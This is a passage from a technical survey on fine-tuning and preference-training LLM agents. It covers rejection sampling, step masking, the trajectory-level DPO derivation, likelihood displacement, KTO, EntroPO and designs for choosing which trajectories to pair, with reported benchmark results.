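Training commonly runs for four to six epochs, or passes through the data. Zhang and colleagues trained their Marathoner model for five epochs on 40,820 teacher trajectories. Tao, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained for four epochs on about 18,000 trajectories in *SWE-Lego*, and their 8-billion-parameter model was still improving in the last epoch.

The effect of a given number of epochs depends on the learning rate, which was 0.000005 for Marathoner and twenty times as high for the small SWE-Lego model. Developers have more reason to stop early when training on the agent's own attempts than on a teacher's, because the model already produces those attempts and extra epochs mainly make it repeat them. Scores on held-out tasks are a better guide to when to stop than the training loss.

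### Gains from the agent's own passes

The policy-gradient argument applies best when the agent trains on its own attempts, but the measured gains from doing so are often small. Chuang and colleagues trained a customer-service agent on its own passing conversations, and its success rate rose from 65.6% to 67.1% on 51 held-out scenarios. Training on GPT-5's passing conversations raised it to 77.3%.

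Pan and colleagues got worse results with a 32-billion-parameter coding agent. After fine-tuning on the 491 teacher trajectories, it solved 15.3% of SWE-bench Lite, an easier subset of SWE-bench. They then sampled six attempts per training task from this agent, added the 868 that passed to the teacher's data, and retrained the base model on the combined set. The score fell to 8.7%. In a more restrictive scaffold, two rounds of training on its own passing attempts raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score from 7.0% to 10.0%, but the 32-billion-parameter model gained less than one percentage point.

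Self-training worked much better in Corrêa and colleagues' experiments on planning puzzles. Over five rounds, a 4-billion-parameter model went from solving 52 of 1,000 block-stacking problems to 154. A version trained on all its attempts, right or wrong, reached only 79 despite using eleven times as much data, so most of the gain came from the grader's selection. But the model practised on the same problems used to measure its progress, whereas a coding agent has to apply what it learns to new projects.

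### Recovering good steps from failed attempts

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning discards most of the data on hard tasks. About 61% of the trajectories published with SWE-smith failed. Some of these attempts found the right file, reproduced the bug and went wrong only at the end, but the grader gives the whole trajectory a 0. *FailForge* (2026) notes that individual bad steps in repository tasks are hard to identify because their consequences may appear much later.

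Passing trajectories also contain mistakes, which the model learns to imitate. Tao and colleagues searched the tool results for error messages and masked the responses that had caused them, such as a call with invalid arguments. They didn't mask responses that led to errors from running tests or reproducing the bug, because those errors are a normal part of the work. The masked mistakes stayed in the context, so the model still learned how to recover from them. Masking raised scores on SWE-bench Verified by 2.0 points for their 8-billion-parameter model and 2.2 points for the 32-billion-parameter one. Including 4,000 failed trajectories that had found the right files raised the smaller model's score by another 1.2 points.

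In *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026) extend the masking to failed attempts, using a language model as critic. After inspecting 20 trajectories by hand, they estimated that even in failures at most 24% of steps were mistakes. They then had Claude Sonnet 4 label each step of 5,000 failed SWE-smith trajectories as good, unnecessary or harmful, at a cost of $660. The developer keeps harmful steps in the context but excludes them from the loss by setting $m$ to 0 for all their tokens in the formula above.

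The student was Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, and the scores are averages over repeated evaluations on SWE-bench Verified:

| Training data | Solved per attempt (%) | Solved at least once in 7 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 7.0 | – |
| 5,000 failures | 28.5 | 42.3 |
| 5,000 failures, harmful steps masked | 29.7 | 43.2 |
| 5,000 passes | 30.9 | 45.8 |
| 5,000 passes and 5,000 failures | 28.5 | 43.8 |
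| The same, harmful steps in failures masked | 32.2 | 45.8 |
| The same, harmful steps in both masked | 29.4 | 41.2 |

Slinko and colleagues report gains over training on all trajectories of 2.4 points for rejection-sampling fine-tuning and 3.7 for their method. Compared with training on passes alone, their method gains 1.3 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.4 to 2.3. The share of tasks solved at least once in seven attempts didn't change, so the recovered steps made the agent more consistent at tasks it could already solve. Their method also used twice as many trajectories. The collection contained nearly 10,000 passes, and training on all of them would have shown whether adding 5,000 masked failures helps more than adding 5,000 passes.

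On 444 hand-labeled steps, the critic found only 28% of the harmful ones, and 40% of the steps it flagged were not harmful. These errors may explain why masking the passing trajectories too lowered the score, while Tao and colleagues gained from masking theirs. An error message is firm evidence that a step went wrong, whereas this critic compared each step with a hypothetical solution path of its own.

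The table's most surprising result is that training only on failed trajectories raised the score from 7.0% to 28.5%, most of the gain from training on passing ones. The trajectories came from stronger models, and the student evidently learned a lot from how those models work, whether or not they succeeded. An agent can't learn this from its own failures, because it already works that way.

Lan and colleagues find useful steps by experiment instead of using a critic. In the simulated store WebShop, GPT-4 solved about 35% of the training tasks, and repeated rounds of rejection-sampling fine-tuning left roughly half of the remaining tasks unsolved. Yet some of GPT-4's failed attempts showed a skill the student lacked, such as clicking through to the next page when everything on the first was too expensive.

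Their method, Exploring Expert Failures, works as follows:

1. Take an expert trajectory and choose five evenly spaced points along it.
2. Put the environment in the state it had at each point, and let the student continue from there.
3. If the student passes from some point on a task it couldn't otherwise solve, treat the expert's actions up to that point as useful. Train on those actions followed by the student's own ending.
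4. If the student passes from one point but fails from the next, assume the expert made a mistake in between. Mask everything up to the later point, and train on a recovery from there if any attempt found one.

With Llama 3 8B as the student, this raised the success rate on WebShop to 58.4%, compared with 53.6% for rejection-sampling fine-tuning with the same number of attempts per task. On ScienceWorld, a simulated laboratory with longer tasks, it reached 68.5%, compared with 62.5%. Adding trajectories from the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo raised the WebShop rate to 62.0%. Simply training on all of GPT-4's trajectories gave 37.2%, compared with 46.4% for training on only the ones that passed.

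This evidence is closer to a grader's result than a critic's assessment is, but a single attempt from each point can succeed or fail by luck. Collecting it also requires restoring the environment to intermediate states, which is easy in a simulated shop. For a coding agent, the developer would have to save the container at each point or replay the commands that led there.

### Why this stage usually comes before DPO

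Imitation teaches an agent the basic procedure well. Pan and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on their 491 trajectories and tested it on SWE-bench Verified. The share of attempts in which it repeated an action three times in a row fell from 39.6% to 21.0%, and the share in which it edited nothing fell from 45.8% to 33.8%. For the 32-billion-parameter model, however, the share of attempts with no edits rose slightly.

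Tao and colleagues tracked the same change during training. Early on, 39% of their agent's failures came from not reproducing the bug. That error disappeared after the first epoch, and running out of turns became the main problem. By the later epochs, the agent mostly failed by editing the wrong place or writing an incorrect fix.

DPO can make better use of failures like these. If the agent can't format a tool call, it produces few passes to pair with its failures, and those pairs mostly contrast working calls with broken ones. *Deep Research* (2025), a survey of research agents, describes supervised fine-tuning as a similar warm-up before online reinforcement learning.

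DPO penalizes movement away from its reference model, so using the fine-tuned model as the reference also helps preserve the tool format. *Agent-RLVR* does this with its supervised baseline. If the reference were the model before fine-tuning, the penalty would favor the habits that fine-tuning removed.

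## Direct preference optimisation for whole trajectories

The DPO loss is derived from an objective that penalises moving away from the reference model, so it has no separate penalty term. Rafailov and colleagues worked out the derivation for single replies. Extending it to an agent's trajectories takes little extra algebra, but the result is exact only under certain conditions.

### From a reward to a loss on pairs

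The starting point is the usual goal of penalized reinforcement learning. For a prompt $x$, the aim is to find the policy that earns the most reward while staying close to the reference model:

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\big\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

A larger $\beta$ makes moving away more expensive. If the policy can be any distribution over attempts, the best one is

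$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The objective equals $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ maximises the objective.

The optimal policy multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by a factor that grows with the reward, and the normalizing term $Z(x)$ makes the results add up to 1. If a pass earns 1, a failure earns 0 and $\beta$ is 0.1, the odds of passing are multiplied by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, and a pass rate of 2% rises to 99.8%. With $\beta = 0.5$, the factor is 7.4 and the 2% pass rate rises only to 13%.

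Computing $Z(x)$ would require a sum over every possible attempt. DPO avoids this by solving the equation for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

Preferences come in through the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons. It sets the probability that a judge prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$ at $\sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$, where $\sigma(v) = 1/(1+e^{-v})$. Only the difference in reward matters. Since $\beta \log Z(x)$ is the same for both attempts, it cancels when we insert the expression for the reward. Putting the policy in training in place of $\pi^*$, and maximizing the probability of the recorded preferences, gives the loss for one pair:

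$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta_\theta(y_w) - \Delta_\theta(y_l)]\big), \qquad \text{where } \Delta_\theta(y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

The log-ratio $\Delta_\theta(y)$ is positive if training has made the attempt more likely and negative if it has made it less likely.

### Why the tool results drop out

An agent's attempt alternates between actions $a_t$ and tool results $o_t$. Let $s_t$ stand for everything in the trajectory before action $t$. The probability of the whole attempt is a product of the policy's probabilities $\pi(a_t \mid s_t)$ and the environment's probabilities $P(o_t \mid s_t, a_t)$. The environment is the same whichever model is acting, so each $P(o_t \mid s_t, a_t)$ appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the ratio and cancels. The loss keeps its form, and the log-ratio becomes a sum over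 the agent's own outputs:

$$\Delta_\theta(y) = \sum_{t} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)}.$$

The cancellation happens within each trajectory's own ratio, so the two attempts can open different files and get different error messages.

A language model also assigns its own probability to the text of a tool result, as it does to any text. That probability changes during training and doesn't cancel, so the developer has to mask those tokens, as in supervised fine-tuning. Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning*, tested the mask on models that solve maths problems with a Python interpreter. Over several rounds of DPO, masking the interpreter's output raised accuracy by 1.1 to 2.5 points for all four models on both benchmarks. With the mask, DPO also beat rejection-sampling fine-tuning by 1.7 to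 4.7 points, which is good evidence that the failed attempts add something. (The losses printed in the paper have the chosen and rejected trajectories swapped. Anyone who copied them literally would train a model to fail.)

### When the result is exact

The normalizing term cancels only if both attempts start from the same prompt. If only one attempt is scored under a prompt that contains a hint, $\beta \log Z$ differs between the two, and the difference stays in the comparison.

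The other condition concerns the environment. Xiong and colleagues show that the reward of a trajectory breaks into three parts:

$$r(y) = \beta\,\Delta^*(y) + V(s_1) + \sum_{t} \Big( V(s_{t+1}) - \mathbb{E}\big[V(s_{t+1}) \mid s_t, a_t\big] \Big).$$

Here $\Delta^*$ is the log-ratio of the optimal policy, and $V(s)$ is the best penalized reward the agent can expect from situation $s$ onwards. $V(s_1)$ corresponds to $\beta \log Z(x)$ and cancels when two trajectories share a prompt. The final sum measures how much better or worse each tool result left the agent than it could have expected. If every action has only one possible result, every term in the sum is zero and the trajectory loss is exact.

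When the environment is random, the loss treats the effects of luck as effects of the agent's actions. Suppose a customer-service agent asks two simulated customers the same question. One gives the order number and the task succeeds, while the other refuses and the task fails. DPO then lowers the probability of whatever the agent wrote after the refusal, even if no reply could have made the task succeed. Correcting for this would require a second network that estimates $V$, which Xiong and colleagues leave to future work.

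For coding agents, the assumption is reasonable because the same command in the same container usually gives the same output. Timeouts and tests that pass only some of the time are exceptions. With a probability of at least 90%, the error is no more than four times the square root of the summed variances of $V$, so a little randomness usually causes only a small error.

### A lower loss with a less likely success

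At the start of training, the policy and the reference model are identical, so both log-ratios are 0 and the loss is $-\log \sigma(0) = 0.693$. Suppose that after some training with $\beta = 0.1$, the chosen trajectory's log-ratio is −3 and the rejected one's is −13. The difference is 10, so the loss is $-\log \sigma(0.1 \times 10) = 0.313$.

By this measure, training is going well. But a log-ratio of −3 means that the probability of the chosen trajectory has fallen to $e^{-3}$, or 5%, of its original value. Any two log-ratios that differ by 10 give the same loss:

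| Chosen log-ratio | Rejected log-ratio | Loss | Change in the chosen trajectory's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.693 | None |
| 5 | −5 | 0.313 | 148 times as likely |
| −3 | −13 | 0.313 | 20 times less likely |
| −20 | −30 | 0.313 | 485 million times less likely |

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) uses the term likelihood displacement for cases where training lowers the probability of the chosen attempt. Since probabilities add up to 1, any probability that the chosen and rejected attempts lose must go to other attempts. The displacement is benign if those other attempts are about as good as the chosen one and catastrophic if they are much worse.

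In their simplest experiment, Razin and colleagues trained the 1-billion-parameter OLMo model on a single prompt to prefer the one-word answer "No" to "Never". The model learned this preference, but the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 while that of "Yes" rose. In a more realistic test, they used DPO to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct refuse unsafe requests more often, but its refusal rate instead fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. For over 70% of the prompts, both sampled responses were refusals, so training mostly made one refusal less likely relative to another.

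The cause is similarity between the two responses. The gradient of the loss pushes the chosen response up and the rejected one down with equal weight, but a model represents similar texts in similar ways, so a push on one moves the other. Razin and colleagues measure this with a score computed from the model's internal vectors. If $H_w$ and $H_l$ are the sums of these vectors over the chosen and rejected responses, the score is

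$$\mathrm{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l \rangle - \|H_w\|^2.$$

Pairs with higher scores caused larger drops in the chosen response's probability, but the number of edits between the two texts did not usefully predict the drop. *DPO-Shift* (2025) gives a similar explanation for the drop and found it on held-out data as well as on the training pairs.

Two attempts at the same bug are likely to be similar in this sense because they share a task description and often read the same files before they diverge. Grading errors make the problem worse. In the earlier illustration of mislabeled software tasks, about 40% of the pairs had two correct patches or two wrong ones, much like the pairs of refusals. Razin and colleagues also found that pairs with longer rejected responses tend to score higher, and failing agents often produce long trajectories because they continue until they hit a limit.

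Displacement is not harmful by itself. In a trajectory of 10,000 tokens, a log-ratio of −3 means that each token became only 0.03% less likely on average, and the agent doesn't need to repeat any particular trajectory word for word. *AIPO* (2024) reports a variant of DPO whose performance kept improving while the probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses both fell. A developer can log the chosen log-ratio alongside the pass rate on held-out tasks. If the log-ratio falls while the pass rate rises, the lost probability is likely going to other good attempts.

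### Adding a supervised term

The usual remedy adds some supervised fine-tuning on the chosen side. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) writes the combined loss as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \frac{\alpha}{|y_w|} \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x),$$

where $|y_w|$ is the length of the chosen response and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the new term. This loss comes from *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (2024). In that paper's experiments on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the chosen responses became less likely under plain DPO but not with the extra term. Supervised fine-tuning alone had a different fault. It raised the probability of the rejected responses almost as much as that of the chosen ones, because nothing in its loss told them apart.

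The extra term doesn't always improve the agent. Xiong and colleagues added it to a 7-billion-parameter model that had already had three epochs of supervised fine-tuning. It kept the chosen responses more likely, but GSM8K accuracy fell from 83.9% to 81.7%. On a copy with only 100 steps of fine-tuning, the term raised accuracy after one round of DPO from 57.8% to 61.0%. They attribute the drop to the term further narrowing the range of a well-trained model's outputs, which hurts later rounds of sampling. An agent that has finished several epochs on its passing trajectories is closer to the first model, so the term is worth testing but shouldn't be the default.

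Long agent trajectories also weaken the supervised term relative to the DPO loss, because the supervised term is averaged over length. At the start of training with $\beta = 0.1$, raising the chosen log-probability by one unit lowers the DPO loss by about $\beta/2$, or 0.05. With $\alpha = 1$, it lowers the supervised term by 0.005 for a 200-token maths answer but by only 0.0001 for a 10,000-token trajectory. A value of $\alpha$ that works on short answers may therefore have almost no effect when training an agent, unless the developer averages the DPO log-ratios over length too.

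Other remedies change the data or the optimizer. In the refusal experiment, adding a supervised term prevented the drop, but training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted similarity scores raised refusal rates more. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) proposes a penalty that keeps the total probability of the responses in each pair steady. Xiong and colleagues got good results with fresh samples from the current model and a learning rate of 2e-7 or 4e-7. At 1e-6, their model's reasoning collapsed after a few steps.

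### The effect of length

Because $\Delta_\theta$ is a sum, small changes add up over a long trajectory. If a failed attempt contains 20,000 tokens of the agent's output, making each token 0.05% less likely lowers the attempt's log-ratio by 10. That alone cuts the loss from 0.693 to 0.313, though the model may have learned nothing about why the attempt failed. If failures are usually longer than successes, the model may mainly learn to stop sooner.

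One answer is to average the log-probability over the tokens in the response. According to *TELLER* (2026), SimPO does this and drops the reference model. *TELLER* keeps the reference model and divides both models' log-probabilities by the length of the response. Averaging changes the scale of the loss, so the developer has to choose $\beta$ again. For example, a difference of 10 spread over 10,000 tokens becomes 0.001, and a $\beta$ of 0.1 reduces it to 0.0001, which leaves almost no signal.

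Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents*, built a length correction for agents, called DMPO. It multiplies the log-ratio of step $t$, counting from 0, in a trajectory of $T$ steps by

$$\phi(t,T) = \gamma^t\, \frac{1-\gamma^{T-t}}{1-\gamma^T},$$

where $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. Early steps count for more. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and 20 steps, the eleventh step has about a quarter of the weight of the first.

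The theoretical case for this correction is disputed. Shi and colleagues argue that without it, a bias remains whenever the two trajectories differ in length. The bias arises because they penalise changes in how often the agent reaches each situation as well as changes in its choices there. Xiong and colleagues use the ordinary penalty, which covers only the choices, and their derivation leaves no such bias in a deterministic environment. *SDPO* (2025), which is unrelated to self-distillation policy optimisation, describes the DMPO correction as heuristic and compares segments of equal length instead.

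The practical case is stronger, though the gains are small. In the simulated laboratory ScienceWorld, plain DPO's performance dropped quickly as the rejected trajectories got longer, while DMPO's stayed more stable. Across two models and three simulated environments, DMPO beat DPO in 8 of 10 comparisons. Its lead was at most 0.025 on a scale from 0 to 1, and it lost one comparison by 0.041. Many of the rejected trajectories in that test consisted of repeated actions or meaningless words, and removing those trajectories raised scores by more than changing the loss had.

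### Choosing β

$\beta$ determines how far apart the two log-ratios must move to reach a given loss. A loss of 0.313 requires a difference of 2 at $\beta = 0.5$, 10 at $\beta = 0.1$ and 100 at $\beta = 0.01$. A small $\beta$ therefore lets the model move further from the reference.

Xiong and colleagues tried all three values of $\beta$ over three rounds of sampling and training. The smallest gave the largest gain in the first round but lost its lead because the model's attempts became too similar to provide useful new pairs. The final GSM8K scores were 81.7% for 0.01, 83.9% for 0.1 and 82.8% for 0.5. A developer who plans only one round could reasonably try a lower value than one who plans several. In those runs, the researchers replaced the reference model with the latest model after each round. When they kept the original reference model at $\beta = 0.1$, the final score was 79.9%.

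The learning rate and the number of steps have to limit how far the policy moves, because $\beta$ alone doesn't. The Bradley–Terry model suits human judges, who sometimes disagree, but with a grader a pass always beats a failure. Only an infinite difference in reward would fit such data perfectly, so the loss keeps falling as the log-ratios move apart and never reaches a minimum. Xiong and colleagues trained for at most one epoch per round, and the model they selected using held-out problems usually came from between steps 150 and 600.

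### Learning from single trajectories with KTO

DPO needs a pass and a failure on the same task. Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO) trains on single trajectories, each labeled desirable or undesirable. With equal weight on both kinds, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KTO}}(y) = \begin{cases} 1 - \sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta_\theta(y) - z_0]\big) & \text{if } y \text{ passed,} \\ 1 - \sigma\big(\beta\,[z_0 - \Delta_\theta(y)]\big) & \text{if } y \text{ failed.} \end{cases}$$

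The reference point $z_0$ is the policy's average divergence from the reference model, which training treats as a constant. The loss pushes passing trajectories above this point and failing ones below it.

This gives some protection against likelihood displacement. In the numerical example, with $z_0 = 0$, the passing trajectory's KTO loss rises from 0.5 to 0.574 as its log-ratio falls from 0 to −3, whereas the DPO loss for the pair falls. The protection is incomplete because the failing trajectory's KTO loss falls by more, from 0.5 to 0.214. Xiong and colleagues got similar accuracy from the two methods, with DPO ahead in most comparisons.

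KTO also needs less memory, since it processes one trajectory at a time, and it can use tasks on which every attempt passed or every attempt failed. Including software tasks on which every attempt failed is risky, though, because their tests may reject correct fixes, which would then count as undesirable examples.

### Loss of diversity and EntroPO

Preference training tends to make an agent's attempts more alike. Xiong and colleagues found that it raised pass@k only for small k. Beyond 16 attempts, the trained models solved about as many problems as the model they started from. Training had made the models more likely to reach solutions the original model could already find, but had not added new ones. This is fine for an agent that gets one attempt, but it limits what a developer can gain by running several attempts and picking the best, or by sampling new preference pairs for another round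 of training.

All passing attempts at a task earn the same reward, so DPO's optimal policy multiplies their probabilities by the same factor. If the reference model produces one correct solution 100 times as often as another, the optimal policy does too. In theory DPO preserves this imbalance, but training on a limited number of pairs can concentrate the policy on even fewer solutions.

EntroPO, from Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Building Coding Agents via Entropy-Enhanced Multi-Turn Preference Optimization*, adds a reward for variety. The measure of variety is entropy, written $H(\pi)$, which is high when the policy spreads its probability over many different attempts. The objective and its optimal policy are

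$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) + \lambda H(\pi), \qquad \pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\beta/(\beta+\lambda)}\, e^{r(x,y)/(\beta+\lambda)}.$$

The exponent on the reference probability is now below 1, which makes rare solutions more likely relative to common ones. Yu and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.1 and $\lambda$ to 0.01, so the exponent is 0.91 and a probability ratio of 100 to 1 between two correct solutions shrinks to 66 to 1.

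Following the same steps as before, and again assuming a deterministic environment, gives a DPO loss with one extra term:

$$-\log \sigma\Big(\beta\,[\Delta_\theta(y_w) - \Delta_\theta(y_l)] + \lambda\,[\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)]\Big),$$

where $\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is again a sum over the agent's own outputs. Suppose the two log-probabilities differ by 300 at the start of training. If the passing attempt is the less likely one, the pair gets about 20 times as much weight in the gradient as it would the other way round. This gives rare successes their larger boost, but longer trajectories also have lower log-probabilities, so the extra term favors pairs in which the success was longer than the failure.

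Yu and colleagues first fine-tuned each model on successful trajectories from a teacher, GLM-4.5. They then sampled attempts from both the fine-tuned model and the teacher on a second set of tasks, graded them with tests, and trained for one epoch with the DPO or KTO version of EntroPO. These are the results on SWE-bench Verified for one attempt per task:

| Model | Start (%) | Supervised fine-tuning (%) | EntroPO, DPO version (%) | EntroPO, KTO version (%) |
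|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 1.7 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.2 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 7.1 | 7.0 | 10.5 | 10.1 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 37.7 | 43.8 | 49.8 | 51.6 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 51.4 | 51.5 | 52.5 | 53.5 |

In a separate test, the agent made 16 attempts at each task and a selection procedure chose one to submit. Qwen3-Coder-30B scored 57.7% with the DPO version and 59.4% with the KTO version. The paper also labels these scores pass@1 because the agent submits only one patch, but they require 16 times as much sampling and a second 30-billion-parameter model to help with selection. They differ from pass@16 because the selector has no access to the hidden tests. It discards attempts that are unfinished, break regression tests or are rated almost certainly wrong by the second model, then picks the remaining attempt with the most steps. On SWE-bench Lite, Yu and colleagues instead picked the attempt with the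 fewest steps, which scored 49.2%, compared with 47.3% for the one with the most. Because the rule changes with the benchmark, the selected scores are a less reliable guide to performance on new tasks.

The whole preference stage, including its new tasks and new teacher trajectories, raised Qwen3-Coder-30B's score six to eight points above supervised fine-tuning. The comparison with plain multi-turn DPO and KTO, which the paper presents as graphs, isolates the effect of the entropy term. EntroPO scored higher than both with a single attempt, and its lead grew with the number of attempts, as expected if its attempts were more varied.

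Yu and colleagues also measured variety directly by comparing a model's internal representations of ten attempts at each task. The average similarity was 0.86 for the DPO version of EntroPO and 0.91 for plain multi-turn DPO, where 1 means identical. This measure is crude, because two trajectories can have different representations and still contain the same fix. Raising the sampling temperature instead of adding the entropy term did not work as well. Plain KTO scored lower at every temperature tested from 0.5 to 1.8 than EntroPO did at 0.7, and it got worse above 0.9.

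## Choosing which trajectories to pair

Sampling usually leaves a developer with many passing and failing attempts that could form DPO pairs, and the model learns different things depending on which two end up together. There are four main designs:

| Chosen side | Rejected side | What the developer needs |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own pass | The agent's own failure | Tasks with mixed results |
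| An expert's pass | The agent's failure | An expert that solves the task |
| A better action or ending from some state | A worse one from the same state | A way to return to that state, or two attempts that both reached it |
| A whole pass | A failure cut off after the offending action | A checker that can locate the action |

### Whole trajectories

Pairing the agent's own successful and failed attempts takes the least extra work, because ordinary sampling already produces both. However, the loss lowers the probability of every step in the failed attempt, including the good ones, unless the two attempts begin with identical steps. Those shared steps contribute the same log-ratio to both sides and cancel, so only the steps after the split count. *Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training* (Ko, Lee et al., 2026) found that 79% of pairs built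 from separately sampled attempts split within the first fifth of the trajectory, which leaves little to cancel.

Song and colleagues used the second design in 2024, in a method they call exploration-based trajectory optimisation (ETO):

1. Fine-tune the model on expert trajectories.
2. Let it attempt each training task once.
3. Compare its reward with the expert's on the same task. The higher-scoring trajectory becomes the chosen one, and ties are dropped.
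4. Train with DPO, using the model from step 2 as the reference, then go back to step 2.

These are the average rewards for Llama-2-7B-Chat, on a scale of 0 to 100. "New" columns contain task variations that were absent from training.

| Method | WebShop | ScienceWorld | ScienceWorld, new | ALFWorld | ALFWorld, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 63.1 | 67.4 | 53.0 | 60.0 | 67.2 |
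| The same, plus the agent's own passes | 63.6 | 71.6 | 54.3 | 62.9 | 66.4 |
| PPO | 64.2 | 59.4 | 51.7 | 22.1 | 29.1 |
| ETO | 67.4 | 73.8 | 65.0 | 68.6 | 72.4 |

ETO scored highest in every column, and it gained most on the new ScienceWorld tasks. Scores on WebShop and ScienceWorld rose for two rounds of training but later declined. On ALFWorld, the agent did worse after the second and third rounds than with supervised fine-tuning alone. Song and colleagues think the model overfitted because every round reused the same expert trajectories.

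They also tried WebShop without an expert, pairing the untuned model's own attempts by reward. DPO alone lowered the model's score from 17.9 to 12.5. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning instead raised it to 48.4, and DPO after that raised it to 51.2. So the first design can work without an expert, but only once the agent has some competence.

When expert trajectories are paired with the model's own, nearly every chosen trajectory comes from the expert and nearly every rejected one from the model, so the model can lower the loss by learning to tell the two sources apart. Fine-tuning on the expert's trajectories first should make the sources more alike. Another problem, which Song and colleagues point out, is that ETO treats a failed attempt as wrong from its first action, even if the mistake came much later.

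### Two branches from the same state

If both sides of a pair share the same history, the loss compares only what the agent did next. Lee, Jeong and colleagues (2026) compared this design with pairing whole trajectories in *SafeBranch*, for an agent doing household tasks in a simulator. When an attempt broke a safety rule, they rolled the simulator back to the step responsible, gave the agent a hint from GPT-4o and sampled another action. They then deleted the hint and paired the new action with the original. A judge model discarded actions that made sense only to an agent that had read the hint.

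On 32 test tasks, the untrained agent finished safely 3.1% of the time. Fine-tuning on the safe actions alone raised this to 21.9%, and training on the branch pairs raised it to 28.1%. Pairing whole safe trajectories with whole unsafe ones gave 0%, even when both trajectories in a pair had completed the task. One task required the agent to wipe a dirty plate before putting a peach on it, and the agent trained on whole trajectories put the peach on the dirty plate and stopped. Branch pairs beat fine-tuning on safe actions by only two tasks, so this experiment is better evidence against whole-trajectory pairs than for choosing branch pairs over fine-tuning on safe actions.

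Ko and colleagues instead start from a successful trajectory, restore the environment at several points along it, and ask a much larger model for different actions at each point. The larger model then plays every branch to the end, so each action gets a pass or a fail. They trained Qwen3-1.7B with ordinary DPO on either these branches or separately sampled attempts. The branches raised its success rate from 76% to 84% on BabyAI, a grid world with written instructions, and from 78% to 94% on BabaIsAI, a puzzle game in which the player can change the rules.

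Several branches from one state may pass, and ordinary DPO has no good use for two passes. Their method, direct diversity optimisation (DDO), keeps them all without ranking them. It trains passing against failing branches with the usual DPO loss, but for two passing branches $u$ and $v$ it sets a target for their relative probability:

$$\frac{q(u)}{q(v)} = \left(\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(u)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(v)}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

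Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}(u)$ is the reference model's probability of taking branch $u$ from that state. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the value they used, a 100-to-1 ratio in the reference model becomes a 10-to-1 target. This is a much stronger correction than EntroPO's. The target is also finite, so this part of the loss stops changing the model's ratio once it reaches the target.

Averaged over BabyAI, BabaIsAI and WebShop, the fine-tuned starting model succeeded 66% of the time. DPO on the branches raised this to 68% and DDO to 76%. The number of distinct successful routes per attempt fell from 0.36 to 0.31 with DPO and rose to 0.40 with DDO. The variety seems useful, because when the researchers replaced one action in a successful BabyAI attempt with a different valid one, the DDO model still finished 75.2% of the time, compared with 69.7% for the DPO model. However, the larger model finished the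 branches, so an action can count as successful even if the small agent couldn't complete the task after taking it.

Both methods require the developer to restore the environment, which is harder with a coding agent than in a simulator. *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (2026) avoids this by searching existing attempts for the point where a failure and a success on the same task diverge. The search yielded only 161 pairs. In an early version, the system prompt in the pairs was shorter than the one the agent ran with, and the agent's reward fell. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, recommends the same approach for web agents, with steps grouped by the state of the page. *BranPO* (2026) uses online training and contrasts different endings to the same beginning.

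Branching helps only if the developer knows which action was better. Song and colleagues also tried step-level pairs. They followed the expert to some point, let the agent choose the next action, and judged that action by the final reward. With ETO's normal settings, the WebShop score fell to 8.3. With a lower learning rate and a larger $\beta$, it was 62.8, slightly below supervised fine-tuning. They suspect the labels were inaccurate, which is plausible because a good action followed by an unrelated mistake becomes a rejected example. *SafeBranch* used explicit safety rules to find the violation, so its labels were probably much more reliable.

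### Repeated actions as rejected examples

Some bad actions can be recognized without a grader. *DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) defines a loop as an action that repeats an earlier tool call with the same arguments and gets the same result. Loops are common when the scaffold summarizes a long history to save space. On CodeGym, a set of coding problems turned into tool-use tasks, Qwen3-8B looped in 29.0% of tasks with its full history and in 57.3% with summaries.

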